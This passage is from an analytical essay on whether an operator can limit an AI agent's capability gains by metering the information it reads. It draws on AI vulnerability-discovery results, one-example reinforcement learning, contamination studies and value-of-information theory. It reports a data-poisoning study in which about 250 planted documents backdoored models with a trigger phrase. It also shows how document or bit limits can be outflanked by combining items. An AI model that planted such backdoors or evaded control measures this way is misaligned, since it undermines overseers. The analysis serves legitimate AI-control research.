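These measurements reflect new observations as well as thought, because an agent working on a security problem uses some of the extra tokens to probe the system it is attacking. But performance also rose by about 22% on mathematics and academic questions, which have no target system to probe. The gains do stop in some areas. On a set of healthcare questions, every model AISI tested levelled off within its usual allowance. Extra computing seems to help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program it has written.

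### An exploit

Programs are good examples of capability that comes from thinking, because the code of many important programs is public. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use, and an exploit is code or data that uses it. If the flaw is in the published code, anyone who has the code already has all the information needed to find it and only has to notice it.

In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe tests of this kind at Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models. They put a program and its source code in a container with no internet connection and gave the model a one-paragraph prompt asking it to find a security vulnerability. The model could read the code and run the program. The code already determined the results of running it, so the model received no information from outside after the start.

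One of the flaws it found was in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw was 27 years old and would have let an attacker crash machines over a network. Finding it took about a thousand runs of the model on OpenBSD, which cost under $20,000 in total and also produced several dozen other findings. The run that found this flaw cost less than $50, but a fair estimate of the cost is nearer $20,000 because, as Carlini and colleagues point out, nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed.

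Carlini and colleagues also report a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used program for handling video. Human reviewers had missed it, and so had automated tools that feed the program millions of test files. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg cost about $10,000 and turned up other flaws. Some of these discoveries are more useful to an attacker than others, and Carlini and colleagues thought it would be difficult to build a working attack on the 16-year-old flaw.

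In the OpenBSD case, the agent opened some source code files and sent no external queries. The operator's counts would have been the same if the agent had read those files and noticed nothing.

The capability gained also depends on the agent that receives the information. Anthropic asked its earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, to turn flaws it had found in part of the Firefox browser into working exploits, and it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, that model succeeded 181 times. The starting material was the same, so no measure of that material could explain the difference.

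### A test with a small hint

A later experiment at Anthropic comes closest to measuring the effect of an insight directly. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes how researchers gave Claude Mythos 5 the unfixed code for 21 known bugs from four open-source projects. In each bug, the program broke a rule it was supposed to follow. Often nobody had written the rule down, so the model had to infer it from the code.

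Given only the code, the model found 11 of the 21 bugs by reviewing it and 8 by trying to argue informally that it was correct. When the model was also told which rule the program broke, the scores rose to 20 and 21, respectively.

Adding a statement of one rule to a whole program was enough to raise the second score from 8 to 21. In a document count, the rule would add only one file. This example is less clean than the RSA key, because a rule may depend on what the programmers wanted, which the code might not fully determine. But the model worked out enough on its own to find about half of the bugs, so a good part of what the researchers told it could already be inferred from the code.

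The model's training data might have included descriptions of some of these bugs. To check, the researchers asked nine models about the bugs without showing them any code. The more recent models recalled most of the bugs that had become public by the end of 2024 and almost none of the later ones. Of the nine bugs that no model recalled, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found none from the code alone, Claude Opus 4.5 found one, and Claude Mythos 5.2 found five. Recall therefore probably helped with the older bugs, but it can't explain all the results. It is also unlikely to explain the effect of the hint, since each model had the same training with and without the hint.

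### How seriously to take the large numbers

Anthropic has since looked for flaws on a much larger scale through Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to its models. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported in May that Mythos Preview had flagged 23,019 possible vulnerabilities in more than 1,000 open-source projects and rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, examined 1,752 of these and confirmed 1,587 as real, but rated only 1,094 high or critical. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities while testing the model. By October, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*, Anthropic put its partners' total for April to July at 129,000 or more verified vulnerabilities.

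Most of these figures come from a company describing its own product, and some people in the field are unimpressed. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports an analysis by Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck. Of 37,966 claimed findings, Anthropic's public register listed only 7,349, and Garrity counted 5,276 of those as real and distinct. Maintainers had fixed 217. The maintainer of curl, a common tool for transferring data, examined 34 reports and judged that 19 weren't vulnerabilities. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) adds that the company could attribute 442 entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities to Anthropic and knew of attackers using only two of them.

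The false reports and duplicates are a good reason not to treat each finding as a unit of capability. An agent with a thousand listed flaws may be able to do no more than an agent with one useful flaw. The low number of fixes is less reassuring than it might look, because an attacker can use a flaw until someone fixes it. Attackers have used few of the published flaws, but we can't infer from that how useful a flaw would be to an agent that found it first and wanted to use it.

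The skill is probably not limited to one company's best model, either. Schneier notes in *Mythos and Cybersecurity* that the security company Aisle reproduced many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller, cheaper public models.

AISI's tests are more useful for judging what an agent could do with flaws once it has found them. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model succeeded on 73% of expert-level tasks, which no model could do before April 2025. It also completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company network in 3 of 10 attempts, and a later version of the model did so in 6 of 10. The attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. The simulated networks had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended company.

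An attack on a network involves a lot of interaction, so a query count would rise, but the operator couldn't reliably judge from it how far the agent had got. Progress did track computing use. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven earlier models and finds that performance rises with the logarithm of the computing they use, with no sign of levelling off, so each tenfold increase in computing brings roughly the same amount of further progress.

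That computing is not very expensive. Bowley, who thinks Anthropic's claims are overstated, reports in *AI "Watershed Moment" or expensive pen tester?* that the best run by Claude Opus 4.6 completed 22 of the 32 steps in around 10 hours, using 100 million tokens and costing about $80. Mythos Preview costs five times as much per token, so a run of the same length would cost about $400. Willison (2026), in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, reports Drew Breunig's conclusion from AISI's results that, to make a system secure, its owners have to use more tokens looking for flaws than attackers will. If Breunig is right, an operator would do better to meter computing than documents.

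### Back to the four requirements

The operator wanted to set each charge before the agent reads the item. The operator can see how long a password is but may not know what it opens. Source code is harder, because a charge that covered everything the agent might later do with OpenBSD's code would have to allow for every flaw that any reader could ever find in it. Before 2026, that would have included a flaw that nobody had noticed in 27 years.

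Charges for separate items also had to add up to a total that tracks the gain. Suppose the agent gets the 50-bit password in two halves and the operator charges one unit per bit, or 25 units for each half. After the first half, the chance of guessing the rest is one in 2^25, or about one in 34 million, so the expected throughput of the guarded channel is 0.03 bits. The second half adds almost a million bits.

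The PIN and the telephone number violate the requirement that the same ceiling be useful for equal totals. A ceiling high enough for the PIN will be far too high for the telephone number, and a ceiling for 50-bit passwords in general has to be high enough for the most valuable thing that any such password protects. The RSA key is an even harder case if the operator counts mutual information. The key adds nothing to the total, so the ceiling for an agent with a total of zero would have to allow it to read all of the owner's encrypted messages.

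An agent can find an exploitable flaw in code by thinking, without violating the inequality G(S, d) ≤ f(C(S)). If it received nothing today, then today's collection S is empty and the gain from S is zero, as the formula requires. But the agent can do more today than it could yesterday. The formula limits only the gains from receiving items, while the operator wanted to limit what the agent can do. To do that, the operator would have to count the flaw as part of the gain from the code, which brings back the problem of setting the charge in advance.

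How useful a piece of information is also depends on the agent's goal. A thief would prefer the PIN to the telephone number, while a salesperson who wants to call the client would prefer the telephone number. A flaw in Firefox is useful to both an attacker and Mozilla, but for opposite purposes, and it is useless to the attacker on any computer whose owner has installed the fix.

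## Allowing for what the receiver already knows

Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview got very different results from the same Firefox code, but the models differ in too many ways to tell which difference mattered. Researchers who train language models have more control, because they can give several models the same data and measure how much each one improves.

### One problem about a sail

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers inside it that determine its output. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a problem and a program checks each final answer. Training then changes the parameters so that attempts like the successful ones become more likely. Developers usually train on thousands of problems, but Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) used only one in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*.

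Their main model was Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a mathematics model from Alibaba with 1.5 billion parameters. Before the training, it solved 36.0% of MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. After training on a single geometry problem, it solved 73.6%. Training on 1,209 problems, including that one, gave the same score.

A second problem worked almost as well. The pressure of wind on a sail varies jointly with the sail's area and the cube of the wind's speed, and at 8 miles per hour the pressure on 2 square feet is 4 pounds. The model has to find the wind speed at which the pressure on 4 square feet is 32 pounds. That speed is the cube root of 2048, or about 12.7 miles per hour, though the answer key gives 12.8. The problem is about 300 characters long.

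Wang and colleagues trained several models on the sail problem alone and tested them on MATH500:

| Model | Before | After | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 3.2% | 43.6% | 40.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 36.0% | 72.8% | 36.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 51.0% | 79.2% | 28.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 40.8% | 45.8% | 5.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 73.4% | 74.6% | 1.2 |

Meta's Llama model started slightly ahead of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and gained about a seventh as much. The problem may have favoured the Qwen model, because Wang and colleagues chose it using that model's results in an earlier training run. But the full set of 1,209 problems raised the Llama model's score even less, by only 2.4 points. The last model in the table is Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B after further training by its developers, which had apparently already produced most of the improvement.

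Wang and colleagues also tested something closer to what an agent does when it reads an archive, which normally leaves its parameters unchanged. They skipped the training and put the sail problem, with a solution the model had written itself, in front of each test question. This raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score from 51.0% to 75.4%. A different worked example, taken from the Qwen developers' own test materials, raised that score only to 54.0% and lowered the 1.5-billion-parameter model's score from 36.0% to 34.6%, although a document count would be one in every case.

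"One example" understates how much went into the training. The model made 1,024 attempts at the problem in each step and trained for well over a thousand steps, so the program checked more than a million attempts. The operator's document count would include none of them.

### Twenty-six bytes

In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) limited how much training could change a model. They used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has about 7.6 billion parameters, and GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems. They kept the original parameters fixed and trained just 13 new ones, which a fixed formula turns into small adjustments throughout the network. At two bytes each, the 13 numbers take up 26 bytes, or 208 bits. With them, the model scored about 91% on GSM8K.

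How impressive that is depends on the starting score, and the paper gives two. The text gives 76%, which makes the gain 15 points. The results table gives 88.2%, which makes the gain less than 4 points, and lists 76.0% as the score of a smaller model with 3 billion parameters. The table takes its starting scores from another group's work, so the test conditions may also have differed.

The results on harder tests are more informative, though their starting scores have the same source. Training 13 parameters raised the model's score on MATH500 from 64.6% to 74.6% and its average over six mathematics tests from 40.3% to 50.1%. Training all 7.6 billion parameters raised the average to 55.2%, so training just 13 parameters, or 26 bytes, produced about two thirds of the improvement from full training.

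Morris and colleagues also tried supervised training, in which the model learns to reproduce worked solutions. With the same 13 parameters, it reached only 83% on GSM8K. A worked solution contains far more bits than a verdict of right or wrong, which contains at most one, so counting bits would lead us to expect supervised training to do better. The researchers hypothesize that nothing in a worked solution marks which of its features matter, so the model uses its few parameters to reproduce wording and layout as well as method. A verdict contains only information about whether the model succeeded.

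The size of the update a model needs also depends on the model. Larger models reached 95% of their best performance with fewer trained parameters than smaller ones. Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models of similar ability, and hardly improved when fewer than five were trained. Morris and colleagues suggest that models with trillions of parameters might need to train only a handful for many tasks, but they didn't test any models that large.

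The model learned from more than 26 bytes of data. During training it made four attempts at each of 7,500 problems in each of three passes, for a total of 90,000 attempts. The verdicts alone could contain up to 90,000 bits, over 400 times the size of the update, and the model also read the problems. The 26 bytes record the result of this training. They are useful only to someone who already has the original model, which takes up about 15 billion bytes, just as a page number is useful only to someone who has the book.

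In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) first trained a model with a large update, then transferred what it had learned into a much smaller one, which on average compresses to about one fifteen-thousandth of the larger update's size. The compressed versions kept 84–97% of the larger versions' performance in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and writing database queries, so the result isn't confined to school mathematics.

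They also prove that if a model does well on thousands of training problems after an update of only a few hundred bits, it must do nearly as well on new problems of the same kind, because the update is too small to hold the answers. In their experiments, the guaranteed accuracy was within 6–11% of the accuracy they measured. This guarantee is valid and based on a count of bits, but it sets a minimum on what the model can do, and the operator needs a maximum.

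The right count is 26 bytes when somebody who has already found the update sends it to someone with a copy of the same model. The recipient gets the improvement without making any of the 90,000 attempts. The same 26 bytes would be useless to an agent that runs on a Llama model.

### When the number of documents does predict the effect

In one set of experiments, the receiver's size made surprisingly little difference. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes models trained on ordinary text plus a small number of documents designed to make them respond abnormally to a particular phrase. About 250 of these documents were enough for every model tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the largest models were trained on more than twenty times as much ordinary text as the smallest.

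The number of planted documents therefore predicted the outcome much better than their share of the total, which supports counting documents. It also means an operator can't make a few harmful documents safe by having the agent read many harmless ones.

But the planted documents changed the models' behaviour without adding a capability. In the main experiments, the models learned to produce nonsense when they saw the phrase. Any language model can already produce nonsense, and training on the documents affected only when these models did so. These results don't suggest that 250 documents would be enough to teach a skill, or that the number needed would be the same for every model.

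### Was the ability already there?

Perhaps the sail problem and the 26 bytes taught the models almost nothing. A few hundred characters about a sail can't contain the rules of algebra, so the models must have learned them earlier. On this view, the new training only got the models to use abilities they had gained in earlier training, and we shouldn't attribute the whole gain to the new data.

Wang and colleagues largely agree. Before any training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B answered the sail problem with 12.7 in 57.8% of its attempts, and they conclude that its reasoning ability was "already buried in the base model." Morris and colleagues suggest that the knowledge needed for GSM8K may already be in the parameters, and that only the style of the answers has to change. For example, learning to write longer solutions improves scores a good deal and may not take many parameters.

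*Thinking Sparks!* (Park, Jeong and Kang, 2025) compares which of a model's attention heads are active in solving problems before and after training. Attention heads are the components that carry information from one part of a text to another. Supervised training activated many new heads, most of which stayed active. Reinforcement learning activated fewer, and many of those became inactive again as the rewards changed. Park and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly improves the use of pathways the model already has.

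That fits the latent-ability explanation, but the method isn't very reliable yet. In a 7-billion-parameter model trained on another model's solutions, switching off the new "reasoning" heads raised the score on one mathematics contest from 40.0% to 53.3%. If those heads held the new ability, the score should have fallen.

Another possible explanation is that the models learned to format their answers correctly. The grading program looks for the final answer inside a special box, and before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B used the box in only 60% of its MATH500 responses. Wang and colleagues therefore tried rewarding the model for any answer the program could read, right or wrong. Training this way on the full set of problems raised its score from 36.0% to about 65%, roughly three quarters of the gain from rewarding correct answers.

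Even when the sail problem's answer was replaced with a number the model never guessed, so that no attempt earned a reward, the best score was still 64.4%. The part of the training procedure that remained active in that run was one that encourages varied output.

Formatting doesn't explain the whole improvement. A second model looked for the correct answer anywhere in the response, not just in the box, and found it in 35.8% of responses before training and 74.6% after. The untrained model did worse partly because it often repeated itself at the end of a response and never reached an answer. An operator should probably count fixing that as a capability gain, since an agent that never finishes its work can't do much with what it knows.

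### Random rewards and memorised problems

The most serious doubt is about contamination, which means that the test problems were already in the model's original training data. Doubts grew after experiments with random rewards, in which a program approves or rejects answers by the equivalent of a coin toss. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, report in their survey that random rewards raised a Qwen model's score on MATH500 by 21.4 points, against 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models gained little or nothing. (OLMo is a family of models whose developers publish their training data.)

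A model that has memorised a test can often complete a problem from its opening words. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could do this for 54.6% of MATH500 problems, while a Llama model could do it for 3.8%. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes Qwen's gains from bad rewards mainly to memorised problems. On a new test that the models couldn't have seen, only correct rewards gave consistent improvement. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), another survey, groups one-example training with the random-reward results and suggests the same possible cause.

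*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) adds that Qwen2.5-Math-7B became better at completing the test problems after training on incorrect rewards, while Llama and OLMo models did not. The training seems to have made memorised answers easier to retrieve. If so, part of the 37-point rise on MATH500 would not carry over to unfamiliar problems and would not be a gain in mathematical ability.

Other researchers dispute how much contamination explains. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that the problems it used for training don't appear among the sources the Qwen developers list, and that random rewards may work by making a model more confident in answers it already favours. Gupta and Joshi treat the question as open.

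Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, tested these explanations with newly generated arithmetic problems, so memorised answers are unlikely to explain the results. They used copies of an OLMo model saved at different stages of its original training. Two of the copies each solved 3.5% of the problems. After the same reinforcement learning with correct rewards, the best run reached 8.5% for one copy and 55% for the other.

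In another experiment, Mao and colleagues took a copy that had read 3,896 billion tokens and one that had read about 5 billion more, from a more carefully selected collection. They trained both on the same written answers with the same random rewards. When the answers came from the later copy, the earlier copy improved by 2.9 percentage points on average and the later one by 13.7. The difference must therefore come from the copies themselves.

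A random reward contains no information about which answers are right. The model can still improve because the problem already determines its answer, as with the RSA key, and the model only lacks a reliable way to compute it.

However, the effect is erratic. Across twelve copies from the later stage of training, the average change with random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8. The highest scores also come from picking the best of many runs, which requires checking the results against the correct answers.

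In a further test, the questions were random strings of tokens. When each string followed an instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning, random-reward training raised one copy's score on real problems from 20.5% to as high as 68.5%. Without the instruction, its score never rose above 23%. The best of 32 runs is a generous measure, but the large possible gain depended on a sentence or two that named the task.

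### A charge that depends on the reader

Even if the latent-ability explanation is entirely correct about where the ability came from, the agent can do something after receiving the item that it couldn't do before, and the operator is trying to limit that change. Contamination is a better reason to discount the figures, since an agent that has memorised a test can't use the answers on other problems. But a small prompt could still get the agent to produce a solution it has memorised.

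The latent-ability explanation makes the operator's job harder. If a small item releases ability that the receiver already has, the gain depends on what the receiver already has. The operator wrote the gain as G(S, d), for a collection of items S and a decision problem d. It should have been G(S, d, r), where r is the receiver's state, including its parameters, what it has already read and how much computing it can do. The right charge for a document x is then c(x, r) instead of c(x), but a meter that records files and requests cannot measure r.

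The operator can't measure r from the agent's initial test score alone. The two OLMo copies had the same score but very different prospects, and the Llama model scored higher than the Qwen model that later overtook it. Mao and colleagues propose a better quantity, reachability, which is the highest performance, averaged over runs, that a model can reach through an agreed set of training methods within an agreed budget.

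Reachability would be the right thing to know, but an upper limit on it is hard to establish. Each training method the operator tries shows that the agent can improve at least as much as it did with that method. Another method might do better, and the operator can't try them all.

The operator could instead deduct from every agent's budget as though that agent were the most responsive one. The sail problem would then use up at least 40 points' worth of the budget, even for the model that gained only 1.2 from it. This would block a lot of harmless reading, and it would still depend on the operator having found the most responsive agent.

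A more promising approach is to draw out the agent's existing ability before the budget starts. The operator trains the agent as hard as possible on the tasks that matter, then measures what it can do. This leaves less ability for a small item of information to release. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, for example, gained little from the sail problem because its developers had already trained it thoroughly in mathematics. The approach works only for tasks the operator thought to include.

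The state also changes every time the agent reads something. A model already trained on the sail problem would gain little from training on it again, so the charge for that problem should fall after the first use. If one document explains a method that makes another usable, the charge for the second should rise once the agent has read the first. Even an operator who set every charge correctly would have to revise them after the agent opened its first file.

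## Checking how separate items and repeated queries add up

How much the operator has to revise depends on how the items combine. Two items are complements for a goal if having one makes the other worth more, as with the two halves of the 50-bit password. They are substitutes if having one makes the other worth less, as with two copies of the same manual.

If all the items in an archive are substitutes, the operator can work out the gain from each one alone and add up the results to get an upper limit on the real gain. If some items are complements, the total can be far below the real gain.

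### Files that are worthless apart

Alvim and colleagues give the example of an encrypted file and its key, which are worth far more together than the sum of what each is worth alone. A very simple cipher is an extreme case. To encrypt a one-bit message, the sender tosses a coin and keeps the result as the key. The sender transmits the bit unchanged on heads and the opposite bit on tails. The transmitted bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the message is, so an eavesdropper learns nothing about the message from the ciphertext alone, or from the key alone, which only records a coin toss. Anyone who has both can read the message. The same method encrypts a message of any length, with a fresh toss for each bit.

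If the operator counted each file by its mutual information with the message, the ciphertext and the key would each add zero to the agent's total, even though the agent could use them together to read the whole message. Counting by length avoids this, because the ciphertext is as long as the message. But, as with the PIN and the telephone number, length does not measure what the message is worth.

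Secret sharing spreads a secret over several files. Adi Shamir published the best-known method in 1979. Suppose the secret is a number from 0 to 10, say 7, and its owner wants any two of three people to be able to recover it together. The owner picks a second number from 0 to 10 at random, say 5, and works out 7 + 5x for x = 1, 2 and 3, keeping only the remainder after division by 11. The results are 1, 6 and 0, and each person gets one.

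The first person knows only that the secret and the random number add up to 1 or 12, which leave the same remainder when divided by 11. Each possible secret fits exactly one random number, so all eleven secrets are still equally likely. If the second person joins, the two can subtract 1 from 6 to get the random number, 5. Taking 5 from 1 gives −4, and adding 11 gives the secret, 7. The third person's share then adds no information about the secret.

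Of the three files, each holding one share, the first an agent reads adds no capability, the second adds all of it, and the third adds none. Any of the files can be the one that adds the capability, depending on the order in which the agent opens them, so no fixed value per file could measure the gain.

A limit on the number of documents can still protect a secret in this setting. With a longer formula in place of 7 + 5x, the owner can split the secret so that recovering it takes 1,001 shares. An agent that may read only 1,000 documents then learns nothing about the secret, provided it can't pool its reading with another agent. This works only because the owner chose to require more shares than the limit allows. If 1,000 shares were enough, the same limit would give no protection.

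To account for combinations, Alvim and colleagues assign a worth to every set of fields in a record instead of to each field. They require only that no set has a negative worth and that adding a field to a set never lowers its worth. This is manageable for a record with a few fields, but a record with 20 fields has about a million sets, and an archive of 1,000 documents has 2^1000 sets of documents.

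### Evidence that helps only in pairs

People design ciphers so that the parts are useless separately, but pieces of ordinary evidence can also be useless on their own. Suppose a pump is in good condition with probability 0.8, and the agent has to say whether it is good or bad. An inspection gives the right verdict 80% of the time, whatever the pump's condition.

With no inspection, the agent says "good" and is right 80% of the time. A favourable report raises the probability that the pump is good to 94%. An unfavourable one lowers it to exactly 50%, so "good" and "bad" are equally likely to be right. The agent therefore can't do better than saying "good" in either case, and its accuracy stays at 80%. The report carries 0.18 bits of information about the pump but doesn't help the agent with this goal.

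The agent now gets a second inspection, whose errors are independent of the first's. If both reports are unfavourable, the probability that the pump is good falls to 20%, and the agent switches its answer to "bad". This happens 16% of the time, and switching then raises the chance of being right from 20% to 80%. Overall accuracy therefore rises by 0.16 × 0.6, or 9.6 percentage points.

| Independent reports | Information about the pump | Accuracy |
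|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 bits | 80.0% |
| 1 | 0.18 bits | 80.0% |
| 2 | 0.32 bits | 89.6% |
| 3 | 0.41 bits | 89.6% |
| 4 | 0.49 bits | 94.2% |

Each report adds fewer bits than the one before it, so the reports are substitutes when measured in bits. But only the second and fourth reports raise accuracy. The third can bring the agent to a tie but never past one, so it never gives the agent a reason to change its answer.

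One report is worthless here, as the medical test was to the guesser, because a single action stays among the best whatever the agent learns from it. De Lara and Gossner (2019) prove the converse in *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information*, that information always has some value if no single action stays among the best whatever the agent learns. Two reports together meet that condition, so they have value.

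If the second inspector copied the first report, the agent's accuracy would stay at 80%. A copied report and an independent one could have the same length and wording, and neither would improve the agent's accuracy if it were the only one the agent read. The operator can't tell from the individual files how much the pair will improve accuracy, because that depends on how the second report was written.

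The same problem occurs on a larger scale with weak evidence. A report that is right only 51% of the time is also no use by itself here, so an operator might let the agent read such reports without counting them against a limit. But ten thousand independent reports of this kind would let the agent judge the pump correctly about 98% of the time.

### Can the operator count on diminishing returns?

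Knowing in advance that the items in an archive are substitutes would help. *Informational Substitutes* (Chen and Waggoner, 2017) defines items as substitutes, for any decision problem, if the value each one adds falls as the agent learns more. In its example, a commuter is deciding whether to take an umbrella. A barometer reading and a look at the sky are substitutes, because either one makes the other less useful. The temperature and the dew point are more like complements, because neither predicts rain well alone, but rain is much more likely when they are close together.

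The strictest version of the definition also covers partial and blurred versions of an item, such as a rounded barometer reading. These have to be covered because an item could show diminishing returns as a whole while one part of it complements something the agent already has.

Chen and Waggoner then study a buyer who can afford only some of the signals and wants the best selection. The operator has a similar problem, since the most an agent could gain from ten documents is the value of the best ten in the archive. If the signals are substitutes, an efficient algorithm can find a selection worth at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best one. An operator who ran it on a known goal could multiply the value of the selection it found by 1.58 to get an upper limit on the value of any selection of that size.

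Chen and Waggoner prove that when signals are complements, no algorithm can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best value without exponentially many evaluations, even if each signal is an independent coin toss. Secret sharing illustrates why. If ten of the 1,000 documents are shares of a secret and any nine of them are useless, testing groups of fewer than ten doesn't help find the shares, and there are about 2.6 × 10^23 ways to choose ten documents from 1,000.

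They also find that, apart from trivial cases, no signals are substitutes for every decision problem. Whether the pump reports are substitutes, for example, depends on the agent's goal. For a forecaster scored with the logarithmic penalty described earlier, the first report is worth 0.18 and the second 0.13, so they are substitutes. For an agent that only has to say "good" or "bad", the same two reports are complements.

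Substitutes cause a milder problem. A document limit counts two copies of a manual as two documents, though the second adds nothing. This overcounting is safe but wasteful, and an operator who knows that half the archive is duplicates might double the limit to compensate. An agent that skips the duplicates could then read twice as much new material as intended.

### The first small amount

The pump reports come in whole units, so perhaps the steps appear only because the reports are so coarse. In *A Nonconcavity in the Value of Information*, Radner and Stiglitz (1984) proved that even when the amount of information can be as small as we like, the first small amount has zero marginal value under certain conditions. Unless the information is useless altogether, there must then be increasing returns over some range.

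Suppose a valve is open or closed with equal probability, and we write 1 for open and 0 for closed. The agent names a number between 0 and 1 and loses the square of its error. With no information it says ½ and loses ¼. Now let a source report the valve's position correctly with probability ½ + θ, where θ measures how much better the source is than a coin toss. The agent's best answer is ½ + θ or ½ − θ, depending on the report, and its expected loss is

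(½ + θ)(½ − θ) = ¼ − θ².

The source is therefore worth θ². It is worth 0.0001 when θ = 0.01 and 0.01 when θ = 0.1, so a source with ten times the edge is worth a hundred times as much. A weak hint moves the agent's answer only slightly, and a slight move makes very little difference to the payoff when the answer is already close to the best one.

*Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information* (Chade and Schlee, 2001) sets out the theorem's conditions. Radner and Stiglitz assumed finitely many states and signals. The signal probabilities must change smoothly as the amount of information rises from zero. The agent's best action must also change continuously, so that with almost no information the agent does almost the same thing whatever the signal. Chade and Schlee extend the result to infinitely many states and signals, and give examples where it fails because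 one of the conditions doesn't hold.

One exception is an agent that starts out indifferent between its options. If the agent only has to guess whether the valve is open, it has no reason to prefer either answer, so even the faintest hint determines which one it picks. Its accuracy rises from ½ to ½ + θ, so the hint is worth θ, and the first small increase in θ is worth as much per unit as any other.

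Evidence can also be rare but conclusive. Suppose a source returns nothing 99% of the time and otherwise reveals the valve's position. It is worth 1% as much as full knowledge, and a source that reveals the position twice as often is worth twice as much. An archive is often more like this than like a slightly biased coin, since most files are useless and one may contain a password.

De Lara and Gossner use an insurance example to show how the agent's position changes the value of information. Someone learns that the probability of losing their property is slightly higher or lower than they thought, by an amount ε. If the risk is so low that they wouldn't insure in either case, the news is worth nothing. If they were undecided about buying insurance, its value is proportional to ε. If they already have insurance and would only adjust the amount, its value is proportional to ε². Making ε ten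 times smaller can therefore divide the value of the news by ten, divide it by a hundred, or leave it at zero, depending on the person's position.

*A tight sufficient condition for Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information* (De Lara and Gilotte, 2007) gives a condition on the information alone, which an operator can use without knowing the agent's goal. The condition concerns the average distance by which the information shifts the agent's probabilities, divided by the amount of information. If this ratio goes to zero as the amount does, the first small amount has zero marginal value whatever the agent's preferences. The condition is tight because, under general assumptions, if the ratio doesn't go to zero, the marginal value is positive for some payoff. The valve source fails the condition because every report shifts the probability by θ, and the hint has positive marginal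 value for an agent whose goal is to guess the valve's position.

### Does it depend on the units?

Radner and Stiglitz acknowledged that the marginal productivity of information depends on how we measure its quantity, so all this may come from an awkward choice of measure. If we measured the valve source in bits, its first small amount would have a positive marginal value, because for small θ the mutual information, like the value, is proportional to θ².

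Chade and Schlee reply that changing the units doesn't help a buyer. If the price of the valve source rises in proportion to θ, a very weak version costs more than it is worth, and measuring the versions in bits changes neither the price nor the value. The operator, unlike the buyer, sets the charges and could make them proportional to bits, but would then have to know how accurate the source is before the agent consults it.

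Another natural measure is the number of independent observations. In several well-known economic models, this measure gives diminishing returns, but Chade and Schlee give an example in which each extra observation can be worth more than the last. An agent chooses the size of a project, a, and earns 2a. The project costs nothing in one state and a² in the other, so an agent that was sure it was in the first state would want the project to be as large as possible. With equal prior probabilities and observations blurred by ordinary random noise, one observation is worth 0.86, two are worth 3.2 in total and three are worth 9.5. Chade and Schlee cite a result by Moscarini and Smith that the value of an extra observation must eventually fall if there are finitely many actions and states.

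Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, gives the strongest argument for diminishing returns. He measures the quantity of information by how far it moves the agent's probabilities on average, using any of a family of measures that includes mutual information. Many sources provide the same quantity, so for each quantity he picks the best one for the agent's decision problem. Measured this way, value never shows increasing returns, and the first small amount is always worth something.

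The proof uses a coin toss. Suppose the best source with 1 bit has a payoff of 10 and the best with 3 bits has a payoff of 20. Tossing a coin to decide which to consult provides 2 bits on average and an expected payoff of 15. The best source with 2 bits must have a payoff of at least 15, so the curve of best payoff against bits can't fall below the straight line between the two points.

Choosing a different source can raise accuracy without increasing the number of bits. One inspection of the pump carries 0.18 bits and leaves accuracy at 80%. A source that reveals the pump's true condition about 25% of the time, and gives no information the rest of the time, also carries 0.18 bits on average but raises accuracy to 85%.

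If value never shows increasing returns, the first small amount of information brings the highest gain per bit, and the operator can use that rate to set a limit on accuracy. For the pump, the most efficient source is one whose rare bad news raises the probability of a bad pump from 20% to 80%. It adds 50 percentage points of accuracy per bit, and no source can do better. So an agent that has received 0.32 bits about the pump, from however many reports, can't be more than 96% accurate. The two independent reports provided that much information and gave 89.6% accuracy. The bit count sets a valid ceiling here, but only for this goal and this prior, and only if the operator measures the information in all the reports together.

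Whitmeyer also looks at the opposite case, in which the agent gets the least useful source for each quantity. If the number of actions is finite, the first small amount of information is worth nothing for almost every prior. Real archives fall between the two cases, because an agent can pick the most useful files it finds but can't get files that don't exist. Its gains can therefore still come in steps like those in the table.

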